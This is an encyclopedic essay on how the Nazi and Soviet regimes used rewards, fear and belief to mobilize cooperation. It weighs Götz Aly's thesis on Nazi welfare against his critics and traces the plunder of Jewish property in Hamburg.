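# Material rewards, plunder and careerism in totalitarian mobilization

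## Reward, belief and fear as reasons to cooperate

Totalitarian mobilization is the effort of a one-party state that tolerates no independent organization to get large numbers of people to take an active part in its aims. The standard examples are Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union under Joseph Stalin. In *The tinpot and the totalitarian*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) adopts the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick's distinction between totalitarian governments, which intervene massively in economic and social life for the sake of some utopian goal, and ordinary autocrats, who mostly leave people alone and enrich themselves. Intervention on that scale needs helpers, whom Hitler's and Stalin's governments recruited with propaganda, terror, and rewards of money, goods, homes and posts. Historians and economists still disagree about how much those rewards mattered compared with conviction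 and fear.

### The two regimes and what they asked of people

Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933. By July his National Socialist (Nazi) Party had banned, broken up or absorbed its rivals, and a new law made it the only legal party. The regime lasted until Germany's surrender in May 1945. Hitler kept the old ministries, courts and army but set up party bodies alongside them. These included the regional party chiefs, called Gauleiter, and the SS, a party guard that Heinrich Himmler expanded to include concentration camps and armed divisions. Himmler also commanded the Gestapo, the secret state police. Most land and businesses stayed in private hands, but the regime dispossessed Jewish owners.

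The Bolsheviks, who soon renamed themselves the Communist Party, took power in Russia in November 1917, founded the Soviet Union in December 1922 and governed it until 1991. Stalin controlled the party from the late 1920s until he died in March 1953. The party's top committee, the Politburo, set policy, and lower committees chose people for important posts. The secret police, part of the NKVD ministry from 1934, arrested, deported and shot people. Because the state owned the factories and much of the urban housing, Soviet rewards tended to be flats, rations or posts, while Germans could more easily receive cash, shops or estates.

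Neither the Soviet nor the Nazi government could carry out its plans with a small band of followers. Stalin's first Five-Year Plan, begun in 1928, drew millions of peasants into industry and construction. Both states fielded armies of millions, and both police forces relied on the public for denunciations. In 1930 and 1931, brigades of party members, workers and poorer peasants went from house to house taking the property of families the state had labelled kulaks, or rich peasants. German officials, bankers and auctioneers helped dispossess Jews. Killing also required many people. Germans and their helpers murdered about six million Jews, and the NKVD shot roughly 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Most people find it much harder to shoot a family than to work an extra factory shift, at least the first time, and any account of why people cooperated has to allow for that difference.

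### A condition for taking part

People might cooperate with a totalitarian regime because they believe in its cause, fear what will happen if they refuse, or gain by cooperating. The political scientist Johannes Gerschewski makes the same division from the ruler's side in *The three pillars of stability* (2013), where he explains the survival of autocracies by legitimation, repression and co-optation.

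The three reasons fit into a single condition. Let R be the reward for taking part, B the satisfaction a person gets from acting on belief, F the penalty he expects for refusing, and C the cost of taking part, including danger and guilt. Let G stand for everything that comes to him either way, such as a tax cut for the whole country. Taking part is worth G + R + B − C to him. Refusing is worth G − F. He takes part when the former is larger, and since G stands on both sides it drops out, which leaves

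R + B + F > C.

F is the expected loss from being punished for refusing, minus the expected loss from being punished despite cooperating. If a refuser has a one in ten chance of a punishment as bad as losing 30 units of money, and cooperators are not punished, F is 3. If the secret police also give six in every hundred cooperators the same punishment, F falls to 1.2, even though the terror has grown.

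In a hypothetical example, party officials in a town ask 100 men to help carry off the belongings of families the police have arrested.

| Invented group | Men | B | F | C | Reward must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced | 10 | 8 | 3 | 6 | nothing |
| Wavering | 20 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Reluctant | 40 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Opposed | 30 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 12 |

If the town offers no reward, ten men turn up. A reward of 2 units each also brings in the waverers, raising the total to thirty. The town then pays 60 units, 20 of them to convinced men who would have come for nothing. Raising the reward to 4 doubles the cost but adds nobody, because no one's threshold lies between 2 and 4. At 6 the reluctant men come as well, and the town pays 420 units for 70 men. A small reward moves people who are already close to cooperating, so its effect depends on how many such people there are.

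A penalty of 5 for refusing, with no reward, would also bring exactly thirty men. So would dividing the job in a way that reduced everyone's sense of guilt by 2. A historian cannot tell from the head count which of these the officials used. There is also no single reason why the waverers come. For a waverer, pay, fear and belief add up to 7 in favor of coming, against 6 for staying at home, so he stays at home if any one of the three disappears.

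The condition simplifies a good deal, so it is more useful for sorting evidence than for describing how anyone thinks. Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who lived under Communist rule in Poland, doubts that such calculations capture how people feel about a regime. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022), he observes that a tiny chance of something immense and a good chance of something modest can have the same expected value yet leave people in quite different states of mind. He also recounts that a friend asked a Cuban economics dean whether she believed what Marx wrote in *Capital*. She replied that it was in the program, so she taught it. Such routine cooperation doesn't fit easily under reward, belief or fear.

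### Benefits for everyone and benefits for those who take part

The central result of *The Logic of Collective Action*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1965), is that G drops out. Olson asked why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the common goal to pay for it alone. In a large group, which he calls "latent", nobody notices whether a given person helps, and that person enjoys the result either way. Olson concluded that a large group of rational people would not act, even if they agreed completely on what they wanted, unless they had a selective incentive. This is either a punishment for those who hold back or a reward for those who contribute. By his definition, the incentive must be worth more to the person than his share of the cost.

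In a dictatorship, a benefit that reaches the entire population gives nobody a reason to inform, confiscate or shoot, because people who do nothing receive it too. It can still matter indirectly, if it makes people fonder of the regime, which raises B, or eases their minds, which lowers C. The desire for the regime to win belongs with G rather than B, because victory comes to the convinced and the indifferent alike. B covers the satisfaction of having done something for that victory.

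The economist Bryan Caplan (1999) raises this point against Wintrobe in a review of his book on dictatorship. Caplan considers a politician who wins local support with a dam or a bridge. If supporters and opponents use the same bridge, he argues, self-interest gives nobody a reason to be a supporter. He accepts that such politicians probably do become popular, and treats that as a puzzle for economic theory. He prefers Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's explanation that much political action is expressive, meaning that people act to stand up for what they think is right, whether or not they benefit.

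Olson's theory explains real upheavals less well. Wintrobe (2003) points out in *Rational Revolutions* that very many people took part in the French Revolution and in Eastern Europe in 1989, and that nobody has suggested organizers paid them all. He discusses Dennis Chong's model of the American civil rights movement, in which taking part becomes more worthwhile as more others do so. The same can hold for cooperation with a state. If the sight of thirty neighbours carrying furniture cut the reluctant men's cost from 8 to 4, a reward of 2 would suffice for them too, and seventy men would come at a third of the earlier price. So a small reward can have a large effect, provided it first brings in enough waverers that the others come to see cooperating as normal.

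### How dictators buy loyalty

Wintrobe starts from what he calls the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler governs by fear, the less people dare to criticize him and the less he knows about his real support. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, restate the problem as a loss of information about discontent. Such a ruler may send police against a threat that does not exist or fail to send them against a real one.

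According to Wintrobe, a dictator can "overpay" supporters with subsidized goods, high wages or favoured projects to give them a reason to be loyal and not just appear so. Wintrobe classifies dictatorships by their levels of repression and loyalty. A "tinpot" has little of either, a tyrant relies on repression alone, and a "timocrat" has loyalty with little repression. Totalitarian rulers, including Hitler, Stalin and Mao, have high levels of both.

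Wintrobe treats loyalty like an investment. When repression rises, ties to the opposition become riskier, and people shift their loyalty to the regime. But repression also makes everyone less safe, including the loyal, so they become less willing to invest in any political tie. The first effect is stronger while the police go after a limited set of targets. Wintrobe's example is the early years of Nazi rule, when Germans who were neither Jews nor open opponents could reasonably suppose that they had nothing to fear. Past some point the second effect becomes stronger, and further terror reduces loyalty to the ruler. In the earlier calculation, F shrinks because terror that falls on everybody gives little reason to cooperate. *On the tendency of revolutions to devour their own children* argues that violence against a revolution's own followers can still raise their effort when it falls on those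 who contribute least.

The payments resemble what economists call efficiency wages, pay above what the person could earn elsewhere. As Caplan explains, the recipient has something to lose, and the ruler can take it away for disloyalty. The threat is stronger under a dictatorship because few good jobs exist outside the state's control. The extra pay is therefore both a reward and a threat. To avoid counting it twice, R can stand for whatever a person keeps by cooperating, and F for anything the state would do to him beyond taking that away.

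The model implies that totalitarian rulers repress more when the economy improves and less when it worsens, as Wintrobe (2001) states outright in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*. Caplan finds the Soviet evidence for this weak because at best it rests on confusing how rich the country was with how fast it was growing. Przeworski objects instead that much recent theory has dwelt on censorship and repression and neglected what rulers actually deliver. He adds that repression can itself be a reward. When the Nazis restricted Jews' access to certain professions, non-Jews gained openings, and he argues that many welcomed the policy for that reason.

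### Three tests of whether reward mattered

The number of participants does not show why they took part, so the evidence has to come from moments when reward, belief or fear changed and the other two did not. Researchers can look for such moments by asking whether participation changes with pay when belief and risk are constant, what people did when refusal went unpunished, and what happened when the reward stopped.

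Comparing participation at different rates of pay is the most direct approach, but also the hardest to carry out cleanly. The best evidence comes from one group before and after a change in the rate, or from similar districts with different rates. But governments tended to raise pay and pressure in the same campaign, and to give the best-paid work to people they already trusted, so a district with high pay and many volunteers may have had more believers.

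F drops out when people can refuse without punishment. In the invented town, with the reward at 2, the convinced men would keep coming and the waverers would stop. Some German policemen refused to shoot Jews and suffered little for it, so the comrades who went on shooting are an obvious case to examine. If people carry on without fear of punishment, R and B together must exceed C, but this doesn't show how much each contributes. Even if the records show no punished refusers, men who expected a court martial at the time may still have acted out of fear.

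When a reward ends, we can see whether loyalty outlasts it. However, rewards and penalties often ended together, as they did in Germany in 1945, when the state behind both collapsed. People also think ahead. Wintrobe thinks the East German police did not fire on demonstrators in 1989 because they accepted that the regime was finished, and he asks what a new government would have done to police who had fired. But past cooperation can keep people loyal. A man living in a deported family's flat has reason to fear the owners' return, so he may stay loyal long after the gifts stop, even if he believes none of the propaganda.

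### Why trials and memoirs mislead

Much of what historians know about individual Nazi killers comes from postwar trials. The sociologist Michael Mann (2012), who studied 1,500 perpetrators in *Nazis, II*, warns that this testimony is biased. The accused said that they had acted out of fear, obeyed orders as disciplined men, or merely done their office duties, and they denied Nazi or racist convictions. Their testimony therefore overstates fear (F) and conceals belief (B).

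Defendants in West German trials had reason to hide greed as well as racial hatred. West German law treated a killing as murder if the killer acted from either of these or another base motive. After 1960, when the time limit for prosecuting manslaughter had run out, a defendant who kept both motives out of the record might escape conviction altogether. Soviet sources are also biased. Applicants to the party had good reason to profess belief in the autobiographies it required, and émigrés had as much reason to stress fear when speaking to Western interviewers.

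Honest witnesses can also be wrong about their motives, because people justify their conduct to themselves. "What are reasons for some are rationalizations for others," Przeworski writes of collaboration and resistance. He allows that belief may follow action: a person who collaborates for a salary can come to hold views that justify taking it. If so, B is partly a product of R, and a sincere statement of conviction made in 1950 is weak evidence of what moved the speaker in 1937. Pay ledgers, applications for confiscated flats and requests for transfer are less affected by this problem because they date from the time and record conduct. But they show only that a man took the money, which the convinced men in the invented town also did.

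## How far the Nazi state bought popular support with benefits

Most benefits the Nazi state gave its citizens did not depend on anything they did for it. By Olson's reasoning, such benefits give nobody a reason to take part, but the historian Götz Aly (2005) argues in *Hitler's Beneficiaries* that they kept the regime in power. In his view, low taxes, generous allowances and cheap foreign goods won over most Germans, and the government paid for them by robbing Jews and the peoples of occupied Europe. Economic historians dispute both that Germans were better off and that foreigners paid most of the cost.

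### What Germans received

About six million Germans had no work when Hitler became chancellor. By 1937 the number had fallen to 1.6 million, according to *The economics of barbarism* (Gluckstein, 2008), a Marxist review of Aly's book. Much of the new work came from rearmament, though Gluckstein points out that before 1939 the formerly unemployed could not easily see where the arms programme was heading.

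From June 1933 newly married couples could borrow up to RM 1,000, more than half a year's pay for an average worker. The loan came as vouchers for furniture and household goods. The bride had to give up paid work, and the state cancelled a quarter of the debt for each child. Officials refused couples they judged racially or politically unfit. A 2007 review of Aly's book by the Center for Holocaust and Genocide Studies at Ramapo College also lists two measures from 1934, a tax credit for married couples and a doubling of public holidays.

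The largest wartime benefit went to the families of conscripted soldiers. In the First World War the imperial government had paid soldiers' wives barely enough to live on, and Hitler believed that misery at home had caused the revolution of November 1918. Aly describes a law of 28 August 1939, four days before the invasion of Poland, that based a family's allowance on its peacetime income, insurance premiums, instalment payments and mortgage. Families paid no tax on the money, and creditors could not seize it. Officials were told to settle doubtful cases in the claimant's favour. Some working-class women could afford to leave their factory jobs, and the government soon capped the allowance at 85 percent of the husband's last net pay.

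Aly calculates that German soldiers' families had on average 72.8 percent of their peacetime income, compared with 38.1 percent for British families and 36.7 percent for American ones. The income also had to support one person fewer, because the army fed the husband. A hypothetical couple with two children who had lived on 200 marks a month, or 50 a head, would have about 146 marks for the remaining three, or 49 a head.

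| Family | Share of peacetime income | Left from 200 marks | Per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, at the cap | 85% | 170 | 57 |
| German, average | 72.8% | 146 | 49 |
| British, average | 38.1% | 76 | 25 |
| American, average | 36.7% | 73 | 24 |

The average German family in this example has almost as much per head as before the war, and the family at the cap has more. After adding soldiers' pay and army rations, Aly can therefore claim that many German families had more to spend in war than in peace. The two countries calculated the benefit differently. Britain paid soldiers' wives a uniform rate, whatever their husbands had earned, according to a wartime article on the US Social Security Administration's website. A uniform rate replaces more of a labourer's wage than of a clerk's, so the poorest British families were probably less far behind the Germans than the averages suggest.

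The allowances cost RM 27.5 billion over the whole war, or nearly 5 billion a year. That is about what the Finance Ministry hoped to raise from the new war taxes of September 1939, according to an estimate Buggeln cites in *Was Nazi Germany an "Accommodating Dictatorship"?*. The decree that introduced those taxes also abolished extra pay for overtime, night work, Sundays and holidays, but the government restored it on 27 November after a public outcry. This reversal supports Aly's view of the regime more directly than any other episode, because the government gave back a benefit in response to public anger. In October 1940 the state went further and stopped taxing overtime pay. The following year it enrolled all pensioners in the national health insurance, which freed them from reliance on churches and public welfare, as John Connelly notes in the London Review of Books. He also repeats Aly's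 finding that four-fifths of Germans never paid a direct war tax.

German soldiers sent home goods from the occupied countries. According to Facing History's *Reaping the Benefits of War*, the German authorities fixed a high exchange rate for the Reichsmark, so soldiers' money went a long way in French or Belgian shops. The authorities also raised military pay, lifted the limits on what soldiers could post or carry home, and made the occupied countries cover the cost. The historian Richard Evans reports in The Nation that more than three million parcels a month went from France to Germany by military post. The future Nobel laureate Heinrich Böll posted coffee from Rotterdam and then butter, soap, eggs and women's shoes from France, while his parents smuggled currency to him inside books and cakes. Evans thinks that Aly, who relies on official records, may undercount the loot, since many soldiers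 broke into houses and took what they wanted.

Food came from occupied Europe on a far larger scale. German officials seized grain in Ukraine and shipped supplies out of Greece while Athens starved, and the army let more than three million Soviet prisoners die of hunger and disease. Germans did not go hungry as they had in the First World War, though their bread was poor and rationed.

### Who paid, in Aly's account

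Aly worked from Finance Ministry files. In *Solicitous dictatorship*, the economic historian Adam Tooze summarizes Aly's finding that ordinary Germans bore only 10 percent of the cost of Hitler's wars, while businesses and people with higher incomes bore 20 percent. By Aly's account, the other 70 percent came from plunder, first of the Jews in Germany and Austria and then of the rest of Europe.

Aly argues from these sums that if Germans had been fanatics, the government could have asked them for sacrifices, as Churchill and Roosevelt did, and sold them war bonds. Hitler refused to issue bonds because, according to Buggeln, he did not want the sales to become a referendum on Germany's chances of victory. Aly also doubts that terror held the population down, since the Gestapo was small and the concentration camps held fewer than 5,000 people in 1936. In the terms of the opening section, he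 rates B and F as low, which leaves R as the main explanation.

Evans rejects the point about terror. He writes in The Nation that by 1936 the regime had moved most of its political prisoners from the camps to ordinary prisons, which held some 23,000 of them, and that party wardens watched every street block. He also finds the argument contradictory, since it's hard to see why the regime spent so much to keep Germans quiet if most of them already supported it before the war.

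Plunder inside Germany mattered less to the budget than Aly's account implies. Nolzen (2005) reports Aly's estimate that at least 9 percent of the Reich's revenue in the last peacetime budget came from Aryanization, the forced transfer of Jewish property. The Center for Holocaust and Genocide Studies cites several reviewers who say that expropriations never exceeded 5 percent of the budget. Jews made up less than 1 percent of the population, and by 1939 rearmament was taking almost 20 percent of national output, so Tooze concludes that the forced sale of Jewish property could not have financed rearmament. Some families gained a good deal by buying a dead neighbour's furniture cheaply at auction, but most families bought nothing.

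### Whether Germans were better off

Aly infers prosperity from the scale of the plunder and the list of gifts. The economic historian Johannes Bähr (2005), in *Die Legende von der "Wohlfühldiktatur"* (the legend of the feel-good dictatorship), objects that Aly offers no solid evidence of living standards. Bähr cites research by Jörg Baten and Andrea Wagner, who found that after 1933 mortality rose in Germany and children's average height fell, unlike in Britain. He attributes this mainly to the government's cuts in food imports. German History in Documents and Images, an online source collection, dates the rationing of butter, lard and margarine to 1 January 1937, well before the war. Bähr also argues that the soldiers' parcels are evidence against Aly, because men who filled their kitbags with butter and soap came from a country where the shops were short of both.

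Aly's case also neglects wages. The social historian Rüdiger Hachtmann (2005), in *Eine klassenbewusste "Gefälligkeitsdiktatur"?*, finds that Aly gives them five lines and tax policy fifty pages. Gross hourly earnings in 1943 were still 8 percent below their 1929 level. Hours were 10.3 percent longer on average in 1941, and in parts of the arms industry men worked more than 60 or even 72 hours a week. Deductions from pay rose from 12.5 percent in 1929 to 18.1 percent after the war began, because workers also had to pay dues to the German Labour Front, the Nazi substitute for trade unions, and make "donations" to the party's winter charity. Hachtmann's longer article, *Öffentlichkeitswirksame Knallfrösche*, breaks the losses down by trade. Bricklayers earned 41 percent less per hour in 1938 than in 1929, and workers in the favoured car and aircraft factories earned about 11 percent less than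 in 1928.

The official cost-of-living index fell by 18.5 percent between 1929 and 1938, which would make up for much of the fall in pay. By that index, real net weekly income rose by 1.4 percent over the same period. But men in industry were working about 5 percent longer, so even on the official figures an hour's work bought slightly less. Hachtmann does not trust the index, partly because its weights no longer matched what workers' families bought, and cites estimates from within the ministries that real weekly income fell by at least 10 percent.

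His comparison starts from 1929, the best year of the Weimar economy, and counts only people who had jobs. A bricklayer earned much less per hour in 1938 than in 1929, but he may have earned nothing in 1932. Families are likely to judge a government against the worst they remember, and by that measure work was probably the greatest benefit the regime provided before the war. Tooze grants that workers gained from full employment, graduates from better prospects and farmers from protection against bankruptcy, though owners of capital gained far more.

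### Tax shares when profits are soaring

Aly argues that the regime spared workers and squeezed the rich, on the evidence that taxes on business rose faster than taxes on wages. The economic historian Mark Spoerer replied that such figures mean little unless we also know how incomes changed. As a hypothetical example, suppose wages total 60 and profits 20, and the state taxes wages at 10 percent and profits at 20 percent. It collects 6 from workers and 4 from owners, so owners pay 40 percent of the tax. If an arms boom then lifts wages to 70 and profits to 50, the same rates bring in 7 from workers and 10 from owners, who now pay 59 percent. Their share has risen because profits grew faster than wages, not because the state turned the tax system against the rich. Owners' after-tax income has grown from 16 to 40, and workers' from 54 to 63.

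In Germany, the richest 1 percent's share of national income rose from 11.4 percent in 1932 to 16.3 percent in 1938, the last year in the data Buggeln uses. Bähr, citing Spoerer's research, reports that companies could also hide part of their profits from the tax office as undisclosed reserves.

In 1942 the state abolished an old tax on house property and made owners pay ten times the annual amount at once, which brought in about RM 8 billion. Aly counts this as a burden on the propertied. Buggeln replies that a house became worth more once it no longer carried the tax, and that owners had little left to buy with the cash they gave up.

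Buggeln accepts part of Aly's picture. Progressive taxes on income and property supplied a growing share of revenue during the war, and Goebbels warned repeatedly that higher taxes could damage the public mood. But deadlock within the regime also limited tax increases. The Labour Front, the Labour Ministry and the army command opposed higher taxes on workers and had Hitler's backing. The Reichsbank and the Economics Ministry opposed higher taxes on business, and Göring wanted relief for high incomes. When victory over France seemed near, the Finance Ministry stopped trying to raise taxes. After comparing Germany with wartime Britain and the United States, Buggeln concludes that neither the stated intentions of German officials nor the tax statistics support Aly's thesis.

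### How 70 percent becomes 25

Historians disagree about how much of the German war effort plunder paid for because they count war finance differently. Tooze estimates in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that foreign contributions covered about 25 percent, and the historian Hein Klemann later raised this to 28 percent. According to Tooze, Aly reached 70 percent because he did not count the money the state borrowed from Germans as a burden on them.

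In the first years of the war, the government placed its debt with banks, savings banks and insurers, so savers were in effect lending to the army without being asked. By Buggeln's figures, German taxes covered 61.7 percent of the Reich's spending in 1938–39 and 36.5 percent two years later.

According to Gluckstein, Aly's three shares are shares of the additional wartime burden, which would mean they also leave out the taxes Germans were already paying. The following sums show how much each omission changes the result. The foreign share is Klemann's, and the tax total is close to Buggeln's for 1940–41. The split between old and new taxes is invented to match Aly's proportions.

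| Source of each 100 marks | Everything counted | Without German loans | Without loans or prewar taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied countries and plunder | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| New taxes on business and the better-off | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| New taxes on ordinary Germans | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Taxes at the prewar level | 24 | 24 | – |
| Loans from Germans | 36 | – | – |
| Total counted | 100 | 64 | 40 |
| Foreign share | 28% | 44% | 70% |

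The amount taken from abroad is the same in every column. Leaving out the loans raises the foreign share from 28 to 44 percent, and also leaving out the older taxes raises it to 70. If the foreign contribution is 25 and the loans 39, the share in the last column is still 68 percent. In this example, leaving out the loans, which Tooze criticizes, accounts for less than half of the rise from 28 to 70 percent.

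Tooze objects to leaving out the loans because borrowing money does not let a country make shells in 1942 with steel and labour from later years. When a saver lends the state 100 marks, she does without 100 marks' worth of goods, and the factory that would have made them makes shells instead. The loan only settles who will owe money to whom later. Hitler's finance minister, Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, wrote in his memoirs that "the burden cannot be transferred to the future." Tooze adds that Aly applies his rule inconsistently, since he counts the whole sum that the French had to lend Germany as an immediate burden on France.

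Aly answered Tooze in the Berlin daily taz on 15 March 2005, under a headline to the effect that he had calculated differently, not wrongly. He said he had started from the state's war revenue. He argued that the loans let the regime postpone the real burden on Germans, and that it meant to shift the debt onto the conquered peoples as soon as possible. He is right about the intention. In 1940 the Finance Ministry assumed that France, Britain and Belgium alone would hand over RM 45 billion once peace came. But that peace never came, and Germans had already gone without the goods. Tooze's figure therefore better shows who bore the cost during the war.

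What savers believed also matters to the question of popular support. Those who expected to spend their growing savings after the war may not have felt that they were paying for it. Aly reads the growth of deposits as a sign of trust in the regime. Bähr objects that savers had nowhere else to put their money, since the government had severely restricted the markets in shares and property, and that from late 1941 it gave tax relief on special savings accounts. Robin Winkler's *Did Nazis save more?* (2013) offers a more direct test for the prewar years. It uses a 1937 survey of household budgets and finds no evidence that the regime's popularity led people to save more than they otherwise would have.

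### Benefits that bred claims

Even large benefits did not automatically produce gratitude. Birthe Kundrus (2014) examines the allowance paid to soldiers' families in *Greasing the palm of the Volksgemeinschaft?* (*Volksgemeinschaft*, or people's community, was the Nazi term for a German nation united by race.) She agrees with Aly that the payments were generous, but not that they left millions of wives content. Families came to regard the money as their due. Neighbours compared what they received, quarrelled over it and appealed to the authorities. Having cash also made people want goods that the shops no longer had.

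Aly mentions the envy and the appetite for more, but judges that the allowances neutralized possible opposition at home. Kundrus sees the quarrels as part of the explanation. A woman who complained to the welfare office assumed that the state owed her a hearing, and officials who took up her complaint confirmed that belief. Kundrus calls this a "smokescreen of solicitude". In her account, loyalty came partly from the money and partly from the feeling of being looked after, which could survive even when officials turned a request down. It grew weaker as the war went on because officials had less and less to offer.

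The allowances were also hard to take back. In 1943 the economics minister, Walther Funk, proposed to tax them, but Hitler, Göring and Goebbels overruled him. "It will be difficult to break out of the spiral," Funk wrote to a colleague. A payment that has become normal earns little new goodwill, but cutting it would still cause anger, so the state may go on paying just to keep the support it already has.

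### The people's car

Some rewards were promised for the future and cost the state nothing in the meantime. In August 1938 the Labour Front opened a savings scheme for the "people's car", later the Volkswagen, which was priced at RM 990. Savers bought stamps worth at least RM 5 a week. At the minimum rate, a car took nearly four years to pay for, and the deposits earned no interest. About 340,000 people joined. After war began in September 1939, the factory turned to military vehicles, and no saver had received a car by the time the regime fell.

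The savings scheme can hardly count as a bribe in the usual sense, because the public paid money to a Nazi organization. Savers held a claim that probably only a victorious Germany would honour, which gave them a private reason to hope for victory. Kundrus thinks such promises were central to the regime's consumer policy. The policy let people imagine a comfortable life after the war, but it risked bitter disappointment if the wait went on too long. Tooze agrees that the government kept the prospect of prosperity in view while rearmament held down what people could buy.

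### What the benefits could not buy

Nearly all of these benefits belong to G, the things that came to a person whether or not he cooperated. A pensioner received his health insurance whether he flew the flag or complained. A soldier's wife drew her allowance because the army had conscripted her husband, and the amount was the same whether or not she denounced anyone. The hope of a car after victory also belongs to G, as does the wish for victory itself. The state excluded Jews from these benefits, but this gave them no incentive to cooperate either, because nothing they did could have ended their exclusion.

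A few benefits did depend on people's actions. Workers got untaxed overtime pay only if they worked the extra hours, and couples got the marriage loan only if the bride left her job and officials found no reason to refuse them. Soldiers bought or stole the contents of the parcels they sent home. Such rewards could raise output, free jobs for men and make a posting to France more attractive, but none of them required anyone to inform on others, confiscate property or shoot people.

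General benefits could still work indirectly. A soldier who knows that the state is paying his rent has one less reason to resent being at the front. Most of the evidence for this effect concerns what the leaders hoped to achieve, and Connelly doubts that they were as frightened of the public as Aly says. Aly writes that Goebbels called in 1943 for urgent measures to prevent an uprising, but Connelly found only confidence that the people would hold out in Goebbels's diary for that September.

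In Britain, which offers a rough comparison, soldiers' families kept about half as large a share of their income as German families did, and the home front also held. Aly would answer that the British believed in their war and so needed less material reward, which fits the opening section's condition that belief can substitute for reward. But that answer depends on German belief having been weak, which his critics deny. Evans thinks nationalism did more than anything else to keep Germans committed to the war.

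Aly uses Böll, who bought butter and soap, as an example of a contented beneficiary. Connelly reread Böll's letters and found that he hated the war and army life throughout, but took it for granted that Germany should win. In December 1943 Böll told his wife that he dreamed of a "colonial existence" in the East after victory. It's hard to say whether that was greed or conviction. Tooze thinks the two were often inseparable. His example is rearmament, which took resources away from housing and consumption but gave many young men a place in a large modern army, which they enjoyed.

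## Selling confiscated Jewish property to the German public

Unlike pensions and family allowances, a share of Jewish property went only to people who tried to get it, by making an offer for a shop, lobbying a party office or bidding at an auction. Aryanization therefore comes closer to Olson's selective incentive. In *The Beneficiaries of "Aryanization"*, the historian Frank Bajohr traced Jewish property in Hamburg from its owners to the people who acquired it. He found that the state usually gained most, and that party officials and a wide range of buyers divided the rest.

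### Taxes that emptied the owner's account

Heinrich Brüning's government introduced the Reich Flight Tax in 1931, before the Nazis took power, to keep capital in the country. Emigrants with more than RM 200,000 had to give up a quarter of their assets. In 1934 the Nazi government lowered the threshold to RM 50,000. As Jews fled, annual revenue from the tax rose from RM 0.9 million in 1932–33 to RM 342 million in 1938–39.

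Emigrants who wanted to take the rest of their money abroad had to change it through the state-controlled German Gold Discount Bank, which kept part of it as a fee.

| From | Fee | Left from each RM 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| January 1934 | about 20% | RM 800 |
| June 1935 | 68% | RM 320 |
| October 1936 | 81% | RM 190 |
| June 1938 | 90% | RM 100 |
| September 1939 | 96% | RM 40 |

Two days after the pogrom of 9–10 November 1938, in which Nazi mobs wrecked synagogues and Jewish shops, the government fined German Jews one billion Reichsmarks (RM). It called the fine an atonement for a young Jew's murder of a German diplomat in Paris. Tax offices collected RM 1.126 billion in five payments.

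Officials could also freeze property before any tax fell due. A law of 1 December 1936 let them block the assets of anyone they suspected of moving capital abroad illegally. It covered every resident but hit Jews hardest. In Hamburg it led to a wave of forced sales, especially of large firms.

On 25 November 1941, the Eleventh Decree to the Reich Citizenship Law took citizenship from all German Jews living abroad and gave the state everything they still owned in Germany. Kleibl and Kiel (2024) explain in *Der Umgang mit Übersiedlungsgut jüdischer Emigrant\*innen in Hamburg und Bremen nach 1939* that the authorities presented the decree as a simpler way of stripping emigrants of their citizenship. The authorities also applied it to Jews the police had deported, on the ground that people who crossed the border had taken up residence abroad.

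### Albert Aronson's four million marks

In July 1938 Albert Aronson was one of the richest businessmen in Hamburg. He owned a chocolate factory, a cigarette-import firm and 36 properties, and Bajohr puts his fortune at more than RM 4 million. Six weeks later he emigrated to London with 1.7 percent of it.

The Regional Tax Administration blocked Aronson's assets on 12 July. To raise money for the move, he borrowed RM 800,000 from the Hamburg bank M. M. Warburg & Co. The Gold Discount Bank kept RM 734,000 of the loan and let him transfer RM 66,000, or £5,413. He had to sell most of his real estate at very low prices to cover the debt. His two firms brought RM 800,000 in a forced sale, less than they were worth, and the money went into an account he could not use. He also paid RM 100,000 into a secret fund of the Gauleiter to get his passport released.

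| Where the money went | RM |
|---|---|
| Fee to the Gold Discount Bank | 734,000 |
| Flight tax | 613,713 |
| Levy of November 1938 | 245,510 |
| The Gauleiter's fund | 100,000 |
| Transferred to London | 66,000 |
| Underpriced sales and the final seizure of 1941 | at least 2,240,000 |

The last figure is the remainder of RM 4 million after the other payments. Bajohr does not say how much of it went to buyers who paid too little and how much to the state in 1941. The levy came three months after Aronson left, so the tax office must have taken it from what he had been forced to leave behind.

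A fair price did not protect Jewish sellers, because the state took more when they received more. In the sale of the Warburg bank, for example, the family agreed on a price of RM 11.6 million for the net assets with two Hamburg merchants, who took over the management. After the value of a branch in Amsterdam was deducted, the family was due RM 6.4 million. It then paid the flight tax, the levy, an emigration fee and RM 1 million for permission to sell, and lost RM 1.08 million on a compulsory exchange of Dutch guilders. These five items came to RM 4.6 million, and Bajohr concludes that taxes and fees eventually consumed everything the family received.

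A buyer who felt uneasy about paying too little could also tell himself, often correctly after 1938, that any extra money would go to the Finance Ministry and not to the seller. In the terms of the opening section, the tax system lowered C, the cost of taking part, for people who might otherwise have hesitated.

### The party's share

Regional party offices wanted their own income from the sales. In Franconia the Gauleiter's office took 25 percent of the purchase price. Bajohr found similar practices in almost every region, although an earlier historian, Helmut Genschel, had thought Franconia exceptional and blamed its violently antisemitic Gauleiter, Julius Streicher. In Thuringia the party took 10 percent to pay old-age pensions to "veterans of the movement", and in the Saar-Palatinate it made Jewish owners hand over 40 percent of what they received.

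Hamburg's Gauleiter, Karl Kaufmann, set up the Hamburg Foundation of 1937 outside the city's budget to finance party formations, protégés and long-standing members who in his view deserved compensation. Some of the money came from Jewish owners, whom party officials threatened until they paid as much as RM 100,000. Buyers of Jewish houses also had to contribute, since many had paid less than the appraised value. The foundation supplied the capital for a company that took over much of the city's Jewish-owned real estate and sold it far below its market price. The "contributions" from those sales went back to the foundation. The company had sold only 280 properties by October 1939, because it did not want to depress prices for Hamburg's other house owners.

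From 1938 the buyer of a Jewish firm needed official permission from Kaufmann's office. He sometimes refused to approve a contract so that the firm could go to a local party leader who had never been in business. Anyone who wanted a Jewish firm therefore had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the party.

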